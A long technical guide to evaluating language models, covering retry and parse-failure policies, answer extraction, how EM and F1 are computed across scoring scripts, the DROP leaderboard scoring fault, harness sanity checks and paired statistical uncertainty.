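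An error message saved as a reply can be marked correct. SecEval limited replies to five tokens, but the hosted endpoint for GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness saved the error messages as replies, and the extractor found letters from A to D in some of them. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%, compared with 81.4% when the limit was 16 tokens.

Retrying would not have fixed this, because the request was invalid. When such an error appears, an evaluator should stop the run and correct the request. Rate limits, timeouts and server faults are usually temporary. If 5% of requests fail at random, three attempts leave about one item in 8,000 without a reply. In practice, failures cluster during outages, so the harness should wait longer after each attempt and try the missing items again later. An evaluator should also investigate repeated timeouts, since they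 may affect the questions that need the longest reasoning.

If some items still have no reply, the evaluator can leave them out for every model. Leaving them out for only one model would mean comparing scores on different questions.

Retrying after a parse failure gives the model a second attempt at the question even though the network didn't fail. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 70% of the time, a wrong one 20% and an unreadable one 10%. If the harness retries each unreadable answer once, and the new answer is independent of the old one, the expected score rises to 77% (70 + 10 × 0.7). Doing this on only one route would create a seven-point gap between two copies of the same model.

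Applying the same retry rule to both routes can still favor one of them. A hosted reasoning model that samples its replies may well give a readable one on the second attempt, but a local model at temperature zero will usually repeat the same unreadable reply. The safest policy is to retry only network and server errors, with the same maximum number of attempts on both routes.

### What to do with unreadable answers

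Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 questions. A has 700 correct answers and 20 unreadable ones, and B has 660 correct and 120 unreadable.

| Treatment of unreadable answers | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave them out | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| Lowest to highest possible score | 70 to 72 | 66 to 78 |

Model A leads by four points if unreadable answers count as wrong, but model B leads by 3.6 if the harness leaves them out. Leaving them out assumes that each model was right as often in its unreadable answers as in its readable ones. This assumption is risky because models may break the required format most often on hard questions.

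The bottom row doesn't depend on that assumption. It gives each model a range, from its score if every unreadable answer is wrong to its score if every one is correct. The ranges overlap, so these counts can't show which model is better. If the same share of both models' unreadable replies contained a correct answer, B would overtake A once that share exceeded 40% (700 + 20 × 0.4 = 660 + 120 × 0.4 = 708). Checking the 140 replies by hand would show which model scored higher.

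The headline score should normally keep every item in the denominator, with the unreadable count next to it. Leaving out unreadable answers can badly distort the score. In the audit, CTI-Bench's own code did this on a task that asks for the type of weakness behind a software flaw. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all the questions gives 0.2%, but that doesn't measure the model's knowledge either, since it scored 70.9% in the repaired pipeline.

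### When following the format is part of the test

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* defends counting format failures as wrong answers on the grounds that they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. This is reasonable, since Gemma-3-4B received the same instruction in both languages and followed it far less often in Korean, which would matter to anyone building a Korean product on it.

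A single score then mixes the ability to answer a question with the ability to follow the required format. A reader who sees a low result on questions about Korean history will blame poor knowledge of the subject, when the model may only have left out the box. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was designed to measure format compliance, so they accepted any clearly stated answer.

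Whether a malformed reply counts as a failure should depend on the benchmark's stated purpose. A test of tool calls or instruction following should count it as one, because software that receives the reply would fail too, but a test of knowledge or reasoning should not. When the purpose is uncertain, the evaluator can publish a strict and a lenient score from the same replies, and the difference shows how much formatting errors lowered each model's score.

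### Validating an extractor by hand

An extractor that works on one model's replies may fail on another's, so the check has to include every model:

1. Draw at random about 100 development replies from each model. Add a separate batch of difficult ones, such as parse failures and replies that two extractors read differently.
2. Write down what counts as a final answer, including what to do when a reply gives several.
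3. Have two people record the final answer in each reply, or "none", without seeing the model's name or the reference answer. They then settle their disagreements.
4. Count, for each model, how often the extractor misses an answer and how often it returns the wrong one.
5. Correct the rule, test it on fresh replies, and freeze it before scoring the test items.

The random sample is for estimating the extractor's error rate, and the difficult batch helps find bugs. The difference in error rates between models matters most. If an extractor wrongly marks down 1% of model A's correct answers and 5% of model B's, it can increase A's lead by as much as four percentage points.

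Checking only the parse failures misses cases where the extractor returned the wrong answer. BenchHub examined 160 replies on which the improved extractor had still failed and found a valid answer in only two. This is good evidence that the extractor rarely misses an answer, but it doesn't show how often it returns the wrong one. In the audit, Primus-Merged often began its replies to SECURE, another of the eight benchmarks, by repeating the list of options, and the extractor took the first letter it found, the A at the top of the list. These replies counted as readable, and the model scored 11.4% on one of the tasks, compared with 78.5% in the repaired pipeline.

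Step 2 matters because some replies have no clear final answer. When asked to classify a software flaw, Llama-3.3-70B named the correct category, then went back and forth between others and never settled on one. GPT-5.4, acting as the reader, recorded no answer, which seems right. A rule that accepted any mention of the correct category would have marked this reply correct.

### Using a second model as the reader

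A model can handle wording that regular expressions don't cover, and the audit's results with GPT-5.4 are encouraging. People agreed with all 80 of its decisions in a random sample, and it was right on 113 of 120 difficult replies (94.2%). Its errors included both crediting answers that the evaluated model had not settled on and missing answers that it had.

One risk is that the reader solves the problem itself or fixes a bad answer. The audit instructed GPT-5.4 not to do this, but also showed it the correct answer before asking it to extract the model's. It would be safer to extract the answer without showing the reader the correct one, then compare the two with ordinary code, at least for letters and numbers.

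A reader may also favor its own replies or those of related models. GPT-5.4 was both the reader and one of the models tested, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' replies. The two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's score was only 0.22 points higher under its own grading than under Claude's. Any self-preference was very small here, where most answers were single letters, but it could be larger with open-ended answers. Agreement between two models can't reveal errors that both make, so the hand-labelled sample is still necessary.

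If the reader's verdict is unreadable, AuditKIT records an error instead of a zero, so the model under test does not lose points for the reader's mistake. The evaluator should use a dated version of a hosted reader, save its verdicts, and grade every model's replies with the same version and instructions.

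## Computing exact match and F1 the same way

Two harnesses can both report "EM" and "F1" but compute them differently. Published scoring scripts differ on whether 3.5 matches 35 and whether an empty answer can be correct. Scoring hosted and local models with different scripts can therefore produce a gap in scores even when the models' answers are identical.

### The formulas and their versions

EM gives each item full credit or no credit, while F1 gives partial credit based on three counts: true positives (TP), which appear in both the answer and the reference; false positives (FP), which appear only in the answer; and false negatives (FN), which appear only in the reference.

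precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The versions of F1 differ in what they count.

| Version | What it counts | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | Words | Short written answers |
| Set F1 | Selected options | Questions with several correct options |
| Class-averaged F1 | Items with a given label, one label at a time | Classification |
| Link F1 | Pairs of connected nodes | Graphs extracted from text |
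| Node F1 | Nodes with matching labels | Graphs extracted from text |

Class-averaged F1 can differ greatly from accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 tweets are civil and a model labels all 100 civil. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0.95 for civil and 0 for uncivil, which average to 0.47. Hilbig's rule for yes/no tasks counts only the positive class, so this model would score 0 if "uncivil" were the positive class.

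The average F1 also depends on the list of classes. If a model averages 0.80 over 20 topics and the harness adds a 21st topic that never occurs and scores it 0, the average falls to 0.76. A label the model invents can also lower the average if the code treats it as a new class.

The evaluator has to decide whether direction counts in link F1. If the reference links are 1→2 and 2→3 and the model outputs 1→2 and 3→2, F1 is 0.50 when direction counts and 1.00 when it doesn't.

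Some studies use the Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), instead of F1. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) uses it for fields with several correct entries. In one of the paper's examples, a model finds one of two entries and scores 0.50. Its F1 would be 0.67.

### Averaging over items or pooling counts

A harness can compute F1 for each item and take the mean, or add up the counts for all items and compute F1 once. The two methods can rank models differently.

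| | Reference | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | B | B (F1 = 1) | A (F1 = 0) |
| Question 2 | A,B,C,D | A (F1 = 0.40) | A,B,C,D (F1 = 1) |
| Mean over items | | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Total counts | | TP 2, FP 0, FN 3 | TP 4, FP 1, FN 1 |
| F1 from pooled counts | | 0.57 | 0.80 |

X leads by 20 points on F1 when the harness averages over questions, but Y leads by 23 when it pools the counts. Pooling gives more weight to questions with many correct options, and Y did well on the question with four. Their exact match scores are the same because each got one question exactly right.

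A third method computes F1 from the mean precision and mean recall. For X, these are 1 and 0.625, which gives an F1 of 0.77.

The names of these methods are ambiguous. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, uses "macro" for averages over questions and "micro" for pooled counts. In classification, "macro F1" usually means the average over classes. Evaluators should therefore report what they averaged over.

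Averaging over items is the better default for question answering because it counts every question equally. Pooling makes sense when the individual links or entries matter most, as in building a database from many documents.

### The SQuAD script, line by line

Many harnesses normalize answers with code written for SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose answers are short phrases from a passage. The scorer for ReCoRD, another reading benchmark, says in its first lines that it borrows functions from the SQuAD script. The official code for SQuAD 1.1, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, normalizes text in four steps:

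| Step | "The U.S. Senate!" | "A" | "A,C,D" | "A, C, D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to lower case | the u.s. senate! | a | a,c,d | a, c, d |
| Delete punctuation | the us senate | a | acd | a c d |
| Replace the words "a", "an" and "the" with a space | us senate | (space) | acd | c d |
| Remove extra spaces | us senate | (empty) | acd | c d |

For EM, the script then checks whether the normalized strings are identical. For F1, it splits them at spaces and counts the words they share, with a repeated word counted as many times as it appears in both. If the reference is "New York" and the answer is "New York New York", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

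These rules work well for phrases like "The U.S. Senate!", but not for option letters, because the script treats the letter A as an article. SQuAD 2.0, which added questions with no answer, has a slightly different script, and there is a copy of it in *squad_utils.py* in the code for the language model XLNet. The table shows how both scripts score option letters.

| Reference | Answer | SQuAD 1.1 (EM, F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (EM, F1) | Correct set scores (EM, F1) |
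|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A | (empty) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A,C,D | A,C | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.80 |
| A,C,D | A, C, D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A, C, D | C, D | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.80 |

In the first two rows, both the reference and the answer become empty strings. The 1.1 script counts two empty strings as an exact match but gives them an F1 of 0 because they share no words. The 2.0 script treats a reference that normalizes to an empty string as a question with no answer, so an empty output gets the maximum exact match and F1 scores.

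Suppose each of four letters is the correct answer to a quarter of the questions. A model that returns nothing would have an EM of 25%. A hosted reasoning model could easily do this by using up its token limit before writing a visible answer. A model that answers every question correctly would get an EM of 100% but, with the 1.1 script, an F1 of only 75%.

T2S-Bench asks for multiple option letters separated by commas without spaces, such as "A,C,D". Deleting the commas turns this into the single word "acd", which doesn't match "ac", so a partly correct answer gets no credit. A model that adds spaces gets zero even if its answer is correct. For option letters, the harness should skip this normalization and compare the answers as sets of letters.

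The scripts also treat missing answers differently. The 1.1 script scores them as zero, while *squad_utils.py* leaves those questions out of the average. If a model answers 760 of 1,000 questions correctly and 50 answers are missing from the file, it scores 76% with the first script and 80% with the second.

### Why selecting everything earns F1

Set F1 gives partial credit for selecting too few or too many options. For example, answering B when the reference is B,D earns an F1 of 0.67 but an EM of 0.

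If the reference is B and the model answers A,B,C,D, EM is again 0. Precision is ¼, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × ¼ × 1 ÷ (¼ + 1) = 0.40. Choosing one letter at random would give an average F1 of 0.25, so a model that can't answer the question scores higher by selecting all four letters.

If *k* of a question's four options are correct, selecting all four gives an F1 of 2*k* / (4 + *k*). That is 0.40 for one correct option, 0.67 for two and 0.86 for three. On a test where 60% of the questions have one correct option and 40% have two, this strategy gets an F1 of 51% and an EM of 0, so a model with an F1 of 50% may not know any of the answers.

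The same problem affects classification. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that a classifier with no information about the items maximizes its expected F1 by labelling them all positive. If half the items are positive, this gives an F1 of 0.67.

Reports should therefore list the scores of simple strategies next to those of the models. For questions that allow multiple selections, useful baselines are selecting everything, choosing one letter at random and always giving the most common answer. *DROP* (2019), a reading benchmark that requires counting and arithmetic, included a baseline model trained without the passages, which had an F1 of 8.6% on the test set. The same type of model scored 28.4% with the passages, so nearly a third of that score was possible without reading them.

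EM needs a baseline too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of models as graders, recommends reporting a figure corrected for chance, such as Cohen's κ, next to EM:

κ = (EM − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With four equally common letters, chance agreement is 25%, so an EM of 70% gives a κ of 0.60.

Real models often make the opposite error and select too few options. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on questions with at least two correct options each, and the best model depended on the metric. OpenAI's o3 had the highest EM (41.8%), GPT-4.1 the highest Jaccard index (75.2%) and Grok 3 Think the highest recall (86.3%). Llama 3.1 70B tied for the highest precision (89.6%), but its EM was only 17.9% because it selected an average of 1.1 too few options.

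In a separate test, telling three models how many options were correct raised their average exact match from 33.0% to 54.0%. Scores are therefore comparable only if every model's prompt includes this hint or none does.

### What went wrong with DROP

In fall 2023, Hugging Face added DROP and two other benchmarks to its Open LLM Leaderboard. Staff member clefourrier (2023) announced in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the team had re-run more than 2,000 models. Most of them had an F1 below 10% on DROP, including some that did well on the other benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post explains what the team found when it analyzed the results with a group called Zeno.

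One fault was in how the code normalized numbers. It split text at spaces but not at line breaks, then converted each piece to a standard number format if it could. A reference of "10" became "10.0". But models typically wrote "10", a blank line and then "Passage:", as if starting the next example in the prompt. The code treated this as one piece, couldn't convert it, and left the 10 unchanged. Since "10" and "10.0" are different strings, the model got no credit for a correct answer.

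The stop rule ended each reply at the first period, which caused two more problems. An answer of 12.25 was cut to 12, and none of the five models the team studied closely got a decimal answer right. Models that had learned the prompt's format well also kept writing past the answer until they reached a period, so better models could score lower. For example, if a model gives the right two-word name and then 20 other words, its precision is 2/22, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.17.

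To test this explanation, the team cut the saved replies at the first line break and recomputed the scores, which then correlated well with those on other benchmarks. But this couldn't restore the missing digits of decimal answers. Hugging Face estimated that correcting the scores properly would require re-running more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the leaderboard until a new version was available.

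The harness had followed DROP's official code closely and scored every model with the same code, but that wasn't enough. The official code had never needed to handle text after the answer, because the models in the original DROP study returned only a phrase or a number. EvalScope, a more recent harness, prompts models to put the answer on a marked final line.

### Numbers, units and several references

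Word-overlap F1 gives credit for wrong numbers. If the reference is "10 yards" and the answer is "12 yards", the SQuAD script gives an F1 of 0.50 because the word "yards" matches. *DROP* sets F1 to 0 whenever the numbers differ.

Deleting punctuation also changes numbers. In the SQuAD script, "3.5" becomes "35" and "-5", typed with a hyphen, becomes "5". VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, has safer rules. According to its *Results Format Overview*, VQA keeps decimal points, removes commas within numbers and converts number words to digits, so "two" matches "2".

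Scoring numeric answers requires a rule for handling units. Arora and colleagues compared answers about Nvidia's 2023 annual report by the first number in each, which fails when one answer is "$26.97 billion" and the other is "26,974 million". This method accepted 38% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, while a grading model accepted 83%. The true share of correct answers is uncertain because the grader belongs to the same model family and may have been too lenient.

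Once converted to dollars, the two amounts still differ by $4 million because of rounding, so the evaluator also has to set a tolerance, such as 0.1%. A test with exact integer answers, like AIME, should have no tolerance. For numeric answers, F1 should equal EM, since a wrong number should get no credit for having the same unit as the reference answer.

The scorer for TAT-QA, a benchmark of questions about financial reports, follows this rule for calculations and counts. It also accepts 0.2342 for 23.42 percent. According to a comment in *tatqa_metric.py*, the scorer uses the official DROP evaluator, but DROP's check for mismatched numbers is switched off, so the code itself is worth reading. The scorer also counts repeated words only once, so "New York New York" scored against "New York" gets an F1 of 1, where the SQuAD script gives 0.67.

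When a question has several acceptable answers, both SQuAD scripts score the model's answer against each reference and keep the highest score. This works only if each reference is a complete answer by itself. If a question requires both B and D and the dataset stores them as a list of references, the scripts give an EM of 1 to a model that answers only B. All models in a comparison also need the same list of references, because adding references can only raise a score.

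### Languages without spaces

The SQuAD script splits text at spaces, so it treats most Chinese answers as a single word. If the reference is 北京市 (Beijing City) and the model answers 北京 (Beijing), F1 is 0. Counting characters instead gives a precision of 1, a recall of ⅔ and an F1 of 0.80. PaddleNLP's *dureader* module, for a Chinese reading benchmark, scores characters by putting spaces between them first.

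The script also deletes only English punctuation and articles, so a Chinese full stop at the end of a correct answer makes EM 0. Hugging Face hosts a version that removes German articles instead, including "die", so it would turn the film title "Die Hard" into "hard". The evaluator should choose the rules by the benchmark's language and use them for every model.

### Matching node labels

Models that extract a graph from text may use different words for the same node, such as "memory store" and "storage". Exact matching would count this difference as an error, so some scorers use soft matching, in which a separate model rates how similar two labels are, often from 0 to 1.

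Average similarity and node F1 are different metrics, but Wang and colleagues use both names for the node score in T2S-Bench. If four pairs of labels have similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the average is 0.60. To compute F1, the harness needs a threshold for what counts as a match. At a threshold of 0.7, two pairs match and F1 is 0.50, but at 0.85 only one pair matches and F1 is 0.25.

The harness also has to decide which labels to compare. Suppose the similarities are:

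| | Reference node 1 | Reference node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted node 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Predicted node 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A greedy method takes the best pair first (0.9), which leaves the worst one (0.1), so it averages 0.50. The best overall matching uses the two pairs at 0.8 and averages 0.80. Arora and colleagues found greedy pairing in several libraries that score tool calls, and replaced it in their own library with a method that finds as many matches as possible. For node labels, a report should name the similarity model, the threshold and the matching method.

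### A test suite for the scorer

An evaluator can catch most of these faults by running a few answer pairs through the scorer before the main run and after every software update. Both routes should use the same scoring code. The two-question example above also tests the averaging, and should give item means of 0.70 for X and 0.50 for Y.

| Type | Reference | Answer | EM | F1 | Fault it can reveal |
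|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A | A | 1 | 1 | Letter A removed as an article |
| Options | A | (empty) | 0 | 0 | Empty output accepted |
| Options | A,C,D | D, A, C | 1 | 1 | Order or spaces affect the score |
| Options | B,D | B | 0 | 0.67 | Letters joined, or treated as alternatives |
| Options | B | A,B,C,D | 0 | 0.40 | Extra selections ignored |
| Short text | Denver Broncos | The Denver Broncos. | 1 | 1 | No normalization |
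| Short text | New York City, or NYC | NYC | 1 | 1 | Only the first reference used |
| Short text | 10 yards | "10", a line break, "yards" | 1 | 1 | Line breaks handled as in DROP |
| Number | 3.5 | 35 | 0 | 0 | Decimal point deleted |
| Number, 0.1% tolerance | 26,974 million | 26.97 billion | 1 | 1 | Units ignored |
| Chinese text | 北京市 | 北京 | 0 | 0.80 | Text split only at spaces |
| Directed links | 1→2, 2→3 | 1→2, 3→2 | 0 | 0.50 | Direction ignored |

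The SQuAD 1.1 script passes only four of the twelve cases. Three are the short-text cases, the kind of answer it was written for. The fourth is the directed-links case, which it scores correctly only because each link is written as a single word.

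## Testing the setup and measuring uncertainty

A scorer that passes every test case can still receive the wrong text if an earlier fault changed the prompt or cut the reply short. The evaluator therefore has to test the whole harness, starting with the quickest checks, which can reveal faults before a full run. Scores vary by chance even when the harness has no faults, so the evaluator also needs to know how large a lead must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

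### Checks with few or no model calls

The easiest check is to run saved replies through the extractor and scorer again. The new scores should match the recorded ones exactly. If the hosted and local runs use separate scripts, the evaluator should also score each route's replies with the other route's script, because any difference is an artifact of scoring. Outsiders can do part of this check when researchers publish results for each item. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) comes with the item scores of all 19 models, so anyone can recompute its tables without a GPU. Checking the extraction would also require the replies.

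Next, the evaluator should read ten randomly chosen raw replies from each model, along with the exact prompts that produced them. A sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one faulty reply if the fault affects 30% of replies, but only a 40% chance if it affects 5%.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a fault that a quick reading could have caught. The harness cut long prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing the end, where the question was, so a prompt with several solved examples could reach the model without its question. Fixing this and seven other faults changed one of the 612 scores by 51 points. But the average change for prompts with five examples was only 1.6 points, so the problem was hard to see in the averages.

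A dummy model is a short script that takes the model's place and returns prepared replies, so the evaluator knows the right score in advance. On a multiple-choice benchmark with 500 questions, useful dummies include:

| What the dummy returns | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The correct letter in the required format | 100% |
| The correct letter on 350 chosen questions and a wrong one on the rest | 70% |
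| Always A | The share of questions whose answer is A |
| Nothing | 0%, with 500 parse failures |
| The correct letter, but only if the request contains the end of the question | 100%, or less if the harness lost text |
| A server error, then the correct letter on the second attempt | 100%, with 500 retries in the log |

If the dummy runs behind a small server that accepts the same requests as the hosted API, the test also covers the code that sends those requests. It doesn't cover the chat template or the inference engine, because the dummy replaces both.

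### Reproducing a published score

The next check is to run a model with a published score and see whether the harness gets a similar result. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, did this with four diffusion language models, which can fill in the words of a reply out of order. They compared 18 of their scores with those published by the models' developers. The median difference was about two points, but two differences were about 13 points.

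The close matches are good evidence that the harness has no gross fault, such as an extractor that fails on every model. The two large gaps could come from differences in how the models were tested. Dream-7B scored 44.5% on HumanEval instead of the published 57.9%, but its developers had sampled replies at a different temperature and cleaned up the code before testing it. Dream-Coder-7B scored 62.4% on MBPP, another programming benchmark, instead of the published 75.9%, but its developers had used a version with 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used one with 500.

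The smaller gaps for CoDA may matter more. All four of its scores were 1.4 to 5.0 points below the published ones, and CoDA is the main competitor to the researchers' own 2-billion-parameter model. In their harness, the new model beats CoDA on six of seven benchmarks, including MBPP, where it scores 34.2% to CoDA's 33.8%. CoDA's published MBPP score is 35.2%, which would put it ahead. When Xue and colleagues tried a different code marker in the prompt, CoDA led by 37.0% to 34.4%. Matching 18 published scores with a median difference of two points therefore does little to support a lead of 0.4 points.

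A published score can also be hard to reproduce because different tests share the same benchmark name. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, in three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. The model scored 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages gave it different answer choices, and each drew its own 300 questions.

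Epoch AI says that trying to replicate known scores through third-party hosts is one of the main reasons evaluating open models takes so long. Adjusting the settings until the score matches doesn't show that the setup is correct, because two faults can cancel out and the published score may come from an unusually favorable setup. A match is more convincing if the evaluator fixed the settings beforehand and reproduces several scores at once.

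### The same-model check

The same-model check tests whether the hosted and local routes give the same model the same score, which the earlier checks don't show. The evaluator runs one open-weight checkpoint through both routes, with the same saved messages, output limit, sampling settings, reasoning settings, extractor and scorer. Only the route differs, so a score gap larger than chance would produce must come from the route.

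If a model answers 390 of 500 questions correctly through a host and 360 in a local run, the gap is 6.0 percentage points. To find the cause, the evaluator compares the two sets of logs, starting with scoring and working back towards the prompt, because rescoring saved replies takes much less compute than generating new ones.

| Stage | What the logs show | Correct answers in the local run after the repair | Remaining gap (points) |
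|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | | 360 | 6.0 |
| Extraction | The extractor missed five correct local answers that followed leftover reasoning text | 365 | 5.0 |
| Output length | 21 local replies hit the limit, because the local server had a lower one than requested | 381 | 1.8 |
| Prompt tokens | Local prompts were one token longer, because of a doubled start token | 387 | 0.6 |

After each repair, the evaluator has to rescore or rerun every question on the affected route, since redoing only the questions marked wrong would unfairly raise the score. The table assumes the new extractor changed none of the hosted scores. The size of each effect can also depend on the order of the repairs. For example, fixing the start token first might have shortened some replies that hit the limit.

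Comparing individual answers can reveal more than comparing scores. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama and the reference library gave different answers to 27% of the GSM8K questions when running the DeepSeek distill, although the scores differed by only 17 points. Comparing reply lengths can also reveal differences. On GPQA-Diamond, the same model's replies were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama than in the reference library.

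At temperature zero, the evaluator can also find the first token where two replies differ. If most pairs diverge within the first few tokens, the prompt or a setting probably differs. Differences that appear later and are scattered across the questions are more typical of rounding. Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama, which had a doubled start token and a repetition penalty, diverged from the reference as early as the 12th token on GPQA-Diamond.

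The remaining 0.6 points in the example may be due to chance, but that doesn't prove that the routes are equivalent. Suppose the model answers 24 questions correctly only through the host and 21 only locally. By the method below, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.0 to 3.2 points, so the check could have missed a route effect as large as the lead the evaluator wants to report. If nearly all of these disagreements come from random variation between runs, averaging four runs on each route would halve the interval's width.

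### What a pass does not cover

A route that works for one model may fail for another. In the GSM8K tests by Pape and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 9.93 points lower in Ollama than in the reference library, and the DeepSeek distill scored 16.60 points lower, but Qwen3 4B scored almost the same in both (90.75% in Ollama and 90.83% in the reference library). An evaluator who had checked only Qwen3 4B would have trusted Ollama and then underestimated the other two models. Each score is an average over twelve seeds, so more repeats would not have revealed the problem. Testing several models helps, especially if they come from the same families as the models in the main comparison and use the same features, such as a reasoning mode.

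An evaluator can't use the gap measured for one model to correct the scores of others. Adding Llama's 9.93 points to the DeepSeek distill's score would still leave it almost seven points too low, and adding them to Qwen3 4B's score would give an accuracy of 100.7%. An evaluator who finds a gap has to fix its cause and run the models again.

The check also can't cover a closed model. A pass shows that the local setup and the code for calling APIs work for an open-weight model, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic serves its own model without faults. A pass at one host doesn't cover another either.

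### The uncertainty of a paired difference

Suppose the harness passes its checks and models A and B answer the same 500 questions. Only A is right on 40 of them, and only B is right on 25. On the other 435, both are right or both are wrong.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and asks how much the result would vary with a different sample. For each question, let *D* be 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The mean of *D* is A's lead:

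(40 − 25) / 500 = 0.030, or 3.0 points.

The variance of *D* is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean. Every question on which only one model is right has a square of 1, so this is

65 / 500 − 0.030² = 0.1291.

The standard error, which measures how far a result typically falls from the true value by chance, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of questions:

√(0.1291 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

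In general, if A alone is right *a* times and B alone *b* times on *n* questions, the standard error is

√(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*.

The 95% interval for A's lead is the lead plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, roughly −0.1 to 6.1 points. It includes zero, so the evidence that A is better falls just short of significance at the 5% level.

An evaluator who knew only that both models scored about 70% would have to treat them as if they had answered different questions. Each score would have a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points, and the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 2.05²), or 2.9 points. The interval would run from −2.7 to 8.7 points. Miller explains that pairing helps because models tend to agree on which questions are hard, so a difficult sample lowers both scores. Pairing requires each model's result on every question, which is a good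 reason to save those results.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. In the version used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, the statistic is

χ² = (|*a* − *b*| − 1)² / (*a* + *b*).

Here the test statistic is 14² / 65 = 3.0, which gives *p* ≈ 0.08. If one of the 25 questions that only B got right had instead been one that only A got right, *p* would have been just under 0.05. Results just above and just below the threshold should be treated much the same.

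The same reasoning shows how many questions a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ at the 5% level, Miller's formula gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of *D* / δ².

Detecting a three-point lead when the variance is 0.1291 takes about 1,100 questions. A 500-question benchmark would miss such a lead too often.

### When the formula gives too small an error

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage or variants of one problem. When Miller accounted for the shared passages in DROP, the standard error of one score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

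In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each math problem from a template. Samples of 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all came from only ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Treating each template as a unit raised this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to estimate reliably how much templates vary. Qiu found that earlier results for other models can help estimate that variation.

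The usual standard error formula is unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of different sizes and found that the formula's nominal 95% intervals covered the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software, for a single score and a Bayesian method for paired comparisons. Miller's simpler formula should usually be adequate on 500 questions, but not on the 30 problems of AIME.

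If the harness averages F1 over questions, the paired method still works, with *D* as the difference between the two models' F1 on each question. If it pools the counts across questions, F1 is not a simple average, so evaluators often use the bootstrap instead. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow on small samples.

Comparing more models creates more chances for one to appear ahead by luck. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) ranks 13 models on 413 questions and tests each model against the one below it. Claude Opus 4.8 is first with 42.9% and GPT-5.5 is second with 40.0%, but the difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.17). Only two of the twelve neighboring pairs differ significantly at the 5% level, so the paper describes the results as tiers.

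Even those two need a stricter test, because twelve tests at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false alarms on average if all the models were equal. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.004. Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over GLM-5.2 (*p* = 0.001) passes, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 (*p* = 0.006) does not. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and also recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

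### What repeated runs can reduce

The uncertainty of a score has at least three sources: the sample of questions, random variation between runs, and the choice of prompt, extractor and other parts of the setup. If the three are independent, the variance of a score is roughly

*Q* / *n* + *R* / (*nK*) + *S* / *m*,

where *n* is the number of questions, *K* the total number of runs and *m* the number of setups those runs are spread over. *Q* measures how much difficulty varies between questions, *R* how much a model's answers to one question vary between runs, and *S* how much scores vary between reasonable setups.

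Repeating a run reduces only the middle term. Every repeat uses the same prompt and extractor, so an extractor that misses 4% of a model's correct answers in one run will miss about 4% in the others too. The average of 100 runs will be very stable but still too low.

In Miller's example of the first two terms, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so *Q* is 1/12 and *R* is 1/6. Suppose there are 500 questions and the setup adds a standard deviation of two points.

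| Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One run with one prompt | 3.0 |
| Ten runs with one prompt | 2.4 |
| Four runs, each with a different prompt | 1.9 |

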